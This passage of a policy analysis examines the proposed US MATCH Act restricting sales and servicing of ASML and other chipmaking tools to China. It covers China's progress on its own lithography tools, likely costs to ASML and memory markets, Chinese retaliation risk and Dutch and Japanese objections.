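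@lithos_graphein thinks a cutoff would backfire. ASML's machines generate performance data that the fabs cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve the next model. If ASML left, Chinese toolmakers would be free to service some $25 billion worth of its machines, copy them part by part and, in this account, get at the data. China could already take a machine apart today, so access to the parts is a weaker argument than access to the data. It is hard to judge from one pseudonymous article how easily Chinese engineers could unlock the data.

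The CNAS researchers expect that ending servicing would slow China's work on its own lithography machines, because China has few high-end lithography engineers and would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. Repairs could slow new designs at first but speed them up later, because the engineers would have learned much more about how a good machine works.

### China's own lithography tools

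Shortly before the CNAS essay appeared, Reuters reported that China had a working prototype EUV tool. Engineers had completed it in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The CNAS researchers expected no commercial version before 2030. TrendForce reports that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS were more doubtful in September 2026 and thought China was unlikely to develop EUV tools within ten years.

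Immersion tools are much further along. In September 2025, SMIC began testing one built by the start-up Yuliangsheng and meant for 28-nanometer chips. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carried a Reuters report that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and the older toolmaker SMEE and started production. Aishengna planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were starting to validate them.

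Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said a handful of machines does not amount to a tool for mass production, which has to stay fast and accurate over thousands of wafers. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have held back output, according to a Tom's Hardware report quoted on Slashdot. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that in November SMEE put the domestic share of key components in its own front-end systems above 90 percent. Even with a domestic machine, Chinese fabs would need to import the light-sensitive coating for the wafers. Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion tools use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's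 first domestic immersion DUV*.

The forecasts for what comes next look further apart than they are:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, reported by TrendForce | High-volume production of immersion tools | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion tools in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometer chips | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV tools in large-scale commercial use for 5-nanometer chips | 2037–2044 |

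A company can mass-produce immersion tools years before anyone makes 7-nanometer chips with them. ASML shipped the first model of its main immersion line in 2009, and TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips in 2018.

The AI Futures Project got its dates by assuming that China would need as long as ASML did. In one method, it judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype about equal to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML needed eight more years to ship a tool capable of 7-nanometer work, and eleven until TSMC used such tools in production, which puts China's dates at 2033 to 2036. The project's other method starts from SMEE's founding in 2002, which gives 2032, or from SMEE's first basic DUV tool in 2011, which gives 2038.

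All of this is based on the history of one company, ASML, and China could move faster. It knows which of ASML's experiments failed and can skip them, it has hired former ASML engineers, and it can use AI systems to help with software and simulation. But China's suppliers do not lead the world, as Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers already did. The forecast also came out a month before the news about Aishengna, although it already accounted for the prototype, so five machines awaiting validation are not very surprising. The CNAS researchers are probably right that China cannot replace ASML's machines this decade, at least for AI chips.

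### Whether a ban would speed them up

Critics of tighter controls say that a ban would make China build its own tools sooner. The CNAS researchers answer that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for more than a decade and will continue whatever Washington does. They also expect the effort to slow if China has less access to foreign tools.

Allen's research at CSIS supports them on Beijing's intentions. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion tools before 2025 and domestic EUV tools before 2030, years before the first major US controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 on, before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that growth may have slowed because the 2022 and 2023 rules deprived these firms of foreign parts and expertise, or because Chinese fabs were spending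 their money on stockpiles of foreign machines. His figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish such data, so they provide little direct evidence about lithography.

CSIS also explains how sales can help a buyer become a competitor. Foreign toolmakers' service teams train customers to get the most out of their machines, and before October 2022 this help sometimes included joint research on advanced processes. China made its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no comparable controls and foreign companies such as Tesla helped build up local suppliers.

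China's progress depends on whether its fabs will use domestic tools, as well as on Beijing's determination. A new lithography tool improves when a good fab runs real wafers on it and reports what goes wrong, but fabs hate doing this because bad tools ruin chips. According to the AI Futures Project, a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. As long as a fab can buy from ASML, it has little reason to try a domestic machine. @lithos_graphein makes the same point using the example of Nikon, whose immersion tools are said to be as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced fabs.

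A ban would remove that obstacle. YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools. YMTC already wanted to replace its suppliers, but the controls left it with less choice. The CNAS researchers' reply does not address this effect on the fabs.

Lithography tools are harder to copy than most of the equipment YMTC replaced, which limits how much a captive customer could speed up their development. If a ban starting in 2027 brought a Chinese tool for 7-nanometer chips forward from 2035 to 2032, China would still go five years without good new machines. The harm would depend largely on how well its engineers kept its existing ASML machines running.

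## What a cutoff would cost, and whether it is worth it

The MATCH Act would write into law most of what Nie, Dorsey and Egan asked for in December 2025. Egan and Nie endorsed it on April 21, 2026, in CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy*. They argue that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so keeping them from China gives Washington only short-lived leverage, while controls on the machines that make chips limit production for years. They call the bill's diplomatic cost "real but justified". The size of that cost depends a good deal on the bill's wording.

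### What the bill would do

The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from April 2, and the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), dates from April 13. Both have Republican and Democratic sponsors, and each contains two bans.

One ban is country-wide and covers the sale and servicing of all immersion DUV tools and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It exempts only fabs that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix already own and run in China.

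The other ban is entity-based. It would apply to Chinese toolmakers, Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and every facility of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC. It would deny them almost any product that US law can reach, and servicing for those products. US law can reach a foreign product if it has any American content or contains a chip made with American technology, so in practice a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could sell these companies almost nothing.

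Egan and Nie describe the bill as a ban on supplying advanced and selected fabs, but its country-wide part would also deny new immersion tools and visits from ASML's engineers to Chinese companies that make only older chips. This would stop those companies from passing new machines on to advanced fabs, but ASML would also lose many customers that have done nothing wrong.

Once the bill became law, US officials would start talks with every allied country that makes the controlled tools. The allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or in late August with the extension. After the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to the allies' tools, either directly, through the foreign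 direct product rule, or by restricting the American components inside them.

A deadline announced so far ahead gives Chinese fabs a reason to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion tools a year, they could receive about 37 more in 150 days, or 59 in 240 days. Both texts require officials, before extending the deadline, to report what they have done about stockpiling.

The April texts differ in three ways that bear on the cost:

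| | House, April 2 | Senate, April 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies named as a concern | 15, mostly toolmakers | 5 |
| When US controls reach an ally's tools | After 150 days, unless officials certify that all allies have matched US controls | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm US security |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The longer House list matters little, because the binding parts of both texts cover every Chinese toolmaker. The trigger matters more, because US controls follow automatically under the House text if an ally does nothing, while the Senate text would let an administration that did not want a fight with the Dutch withhold the finding that diplomacy had failed. The House version would expire after five years, in late 2031, just before the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's forecast for Chinese immersion tools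 that can make 7-nanometer chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on April 22 by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports, without naming a source, that negotiators have since weakened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The April texts also used licenses, but required officials to refuse them. Without that requirement, officials would decide how much servicing continued.

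In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement in any case. Reiners also notes that President Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. Lenient enforcement could undo much of the bill's purpose. China already has enough immersion tools for its present AI chip targets, so the early effect of a cutoff depends mainly on servicing. If officials permit most servicing, Washington will have angered its allies over a sales ban that does little for several years.

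In July, members of Congress moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one on its own. Until November, Reiners thought the MATCH Act was unlikely to pass, but then a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips weakened the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and strengthened Congress's China hawks.

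Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. As of December 5, Congress had not voted. A year earlier, the Senate had passed another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, Lawfare reports.

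### Lost sales

The December 2025 CNAS article concedes that the burden would be uneven, because the allied companies ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would lose business while American chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. It does not estimate the losses.

ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of the bill by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. The company expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. JPMorgan expects it to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令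 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

These estimates are compatible. If $9 billion is roughly a year of ASML's Chinese business, and that business is 20 percent of its revenue, then its total revenue is about $45 billion. A 10 percent loss would therefore be half of the Chinese business. ASML could keep some of the other half by serving foreign-owned fabs in China, and customers elsewhere could buy some of the machines.

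Egan and Nie call the lost revenue manageable because demand for AI chips is growing fast and chipmakers outside China are building and equipping new fabs. The argument works best if ASML is short of capacity, since it can then sell the machines China cannot buy to someone else and lose nothing. If ASML has spare capacity, strong demand elsewhere helps it bear the loss but does not reduce it. Customers outside China took only about 39 immersion systems in 2024 and could not plausibly have absorbed China's 90 as well. The argument is stronger now because the AI boom has since raised demand and China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen.

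It does not apply to servicing, because ASML cannot find another customer for the maintenance of a machine in Shanghai. Reiners points out that the company has contracts to service the machines it has already sold there.

American toolmakers would lose sales too. The December proposal concerned immersion tools, which no American company makes, but the MATCH Act also covers etching and deposition tools and, according to Egan and Nie, would restrict CXMT and Hua Hong for the first time. An anonymous explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, puts the 2025 China revenue at risk for the three big American toolmakers at about $19 billion. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because they could still sell to some Chinese customers. But they would no longer lose orders to foreign rivals through backfilling.

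### Memory chips

AI data centers need a lot of memory, which is scarce. Benson and Linafelter report that memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that forecasters expected data centers to account for 70 percent of demand that year. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and YMTC makes NAND, which stores data when the power is off. Both depend heavily on ASML's machines. If they lost new tools and servicing, their output would fall and buyers everywhere would pay more.

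Benson and Linafelter do not estimate how much more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two companies made 10 percent of the world's memory chips and lost a fifth of their output. World supply would fall by 2 percent. If each 1 percent of missing supply raised prices by 5 percent, prices would rise by about 10 percent. That is small compared with the rise in early 2026, but data centers would pay much of it, so American AI companies, which the December article counts among the winners, would bear part of the cost.

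The exemption for foreign-owned fabs limits the damage, because Samsung and SK Hynix could keep making memory in their existing Chinese plants. Some of the harm to CXMT is intended, because Huawei needs advanced memory for its AI chips and a shortage is one of the things limiting how many it can make.

### Retaliation

A ban "would inevitably invite Chinese retaliation", according to the December article, but the article does not estimate how large that retaliation would be. The April article does not mention retaliation. The lack of an estimate is a serious omission, because retaliation is the cost with the least obvious upper limit.

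China has retaliated in ways that hurt companies with no part in the original dispute. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. Benson and Linafelter attribute the decision partly to US pressure. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. European companies also suffered when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures. In April 2026 Beijing issued new regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single system.

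A forecast of ASML's revenue would not include the cost of Chinese retaliation. Suppose the ban costs ASML $4.5 billion a year, half of the $9 billion estimate, and there is a one-in-five chance that China responds in a way that costs European industry $25 billion. The expected cost of retaliation is then $5 billion, more than ASML's annual loss. The one-in-five chance and the $25 billion are made up, but calling the total cost "modest", as the December article does, requires some estimate of both.

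The risk of retaliation also gives the Dutch government a reason not to cooperate. It becomes the obvious target if it adopts the controls itself, but if it lets the deadline pass and Washington imposes them, it can tell Beijing that it had no choice. Reiners doubts that this would help much. He thinks that if the United States forced ASML to stop servicing Chinese machines, Beijing would probably punish the Netherlands anyway, to discourage other countries from siding too closely with Washington.

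### Whether allies would absorb the shock

Egan and Nie admit that tariffs, sudden reversals and unequal sacrifices have made allies resentful, but conclude that relations have "already absorbed major shocks" and that one more firm step is unlikely to break them.

Benson and Linafelter draw the opposite conclusion from much the same history. They think tariffs, Trump's remarks about Japan and his threats to invade a NATO ally have made it harder for Dutch or Japanese politicians to agree to anything Washington asks. Past shocks can support either reading, because an alliance that has survived several may be sturdy, or the allies may have less patience for the next one. Kilcrease credited the 2023 deal partly to goodwill, which has since declined.

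The Dutch government and parliament have both objected to the MATCH Act. On November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should settle export controls by consultation.

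Governments often protest before a vote and comply afterward, so these statements are weak evidence that relations would break down. They are better evidence that the Netherlands would not adopt matching controls within 150 days. The United States would then have to impose its own rules on ASML and enforce them without much Dutch help. Even if the alliance survived, Dutch officials could stop sharing information about suspicious shipments, which would make the controls less effective.

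The Netherlands and Japan may also be unable to act in time. A ban on servicing may well need new legislation, and 150 days is a short time to pass it. Benson and Linafelter go further and write that neither country can impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but both did so in 2023. On the US side, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated the earlier deals, and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

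Japan's reaction is harder to judge because reporting on the dispute focuses on ASML. According to the December article, two of the three companies expected to lose business are Japanese, and 葉 adds Canon to those under pressure. If Tokyo refused to cooperate, the US would have to enforce the bill against Japanese toolmakers too.

A disagreement about what allies have to gain underlies the dispute over method. Egan and Nie say that American leadership in AI serves the whole alliance, and that every country with a technological advantage over China would lose if China caught up in chipmaking tools. Reiners replies that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe even benefits when Chinese models compete with the closed American ones. He says Europe is becoming tougher on China, but mainly to protect its own industry. If he is right, the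 Dutch would bear losses for a benefit that goes mostly to the United States, and past shocks would be weak evidence of whether they would keep doing so.

### America's own chip sales

Egan and Nie accept as fair the allies' complaint that Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese revenue while still letting American companies sell some advanced AI chips to China. They call this "a hard ask" and say the United States must show that it will bear costs too, by tightening its own chip controls.

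Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. To a Dutch official, the policy looks like proof that the US government will trade away a security control for money. Egan and Nie say allies already see export controls as open to bargaining, because the White House appears open to business with China while Congress writes bills like the MATCH Act. The White House has done little to correct that impression. When EU officials raised the bill, the White House told them the bill was Congress's own initiative, according to a European official whom 葉 cites.

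Every Nvidia H200 that reaches a Chinese data center adds to the computing power that tool controls are meant to limit, and it is a better chip than China can make in quantity. If Washington permits such sales on a large scale, the controls will cost ASML revenue to create a chip shortage that Nvidia's exports then relieve.

The defense bill would partly meet Egan and Nie's condition. The AI Overwatch Act, one of two bills attached to it alongside the MATCH Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. But H200 sales could still be approved case by case, and the ban on Blackwell-class sales could expire long before the House version of the tool controls.

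Nvidia's actual losses are larger than one would expect from the law. It has stopped selling H200s under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. An American negotiator could cite these losses, but they would be more persuasive if Washington had given up the right to approve the sales.

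### Who would keep count

Kilcrease asked Congress in 2024 to create an office that would measure whether export controls work, but the MATCH Act would not create one. Both April texts require an annual report to Congress. It would list the controlled tools and the companies that own restricted fabs, compare allied controls, summarize US diplomacy and certify that the license requirements are in place. Officials would not have to say whether China's chip output had slowed, what allied companies had lost, or how China had retaliated.

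Kilcrease does not appear to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act, and her earlier work does not make clear what position she would take. An office like the one she proposed could at least test the claim that China's immersion tools would degrade within a year. It would need to start work before the cutoff, because the best evidence would be ASML's service records, which would end when the servicing stopped.
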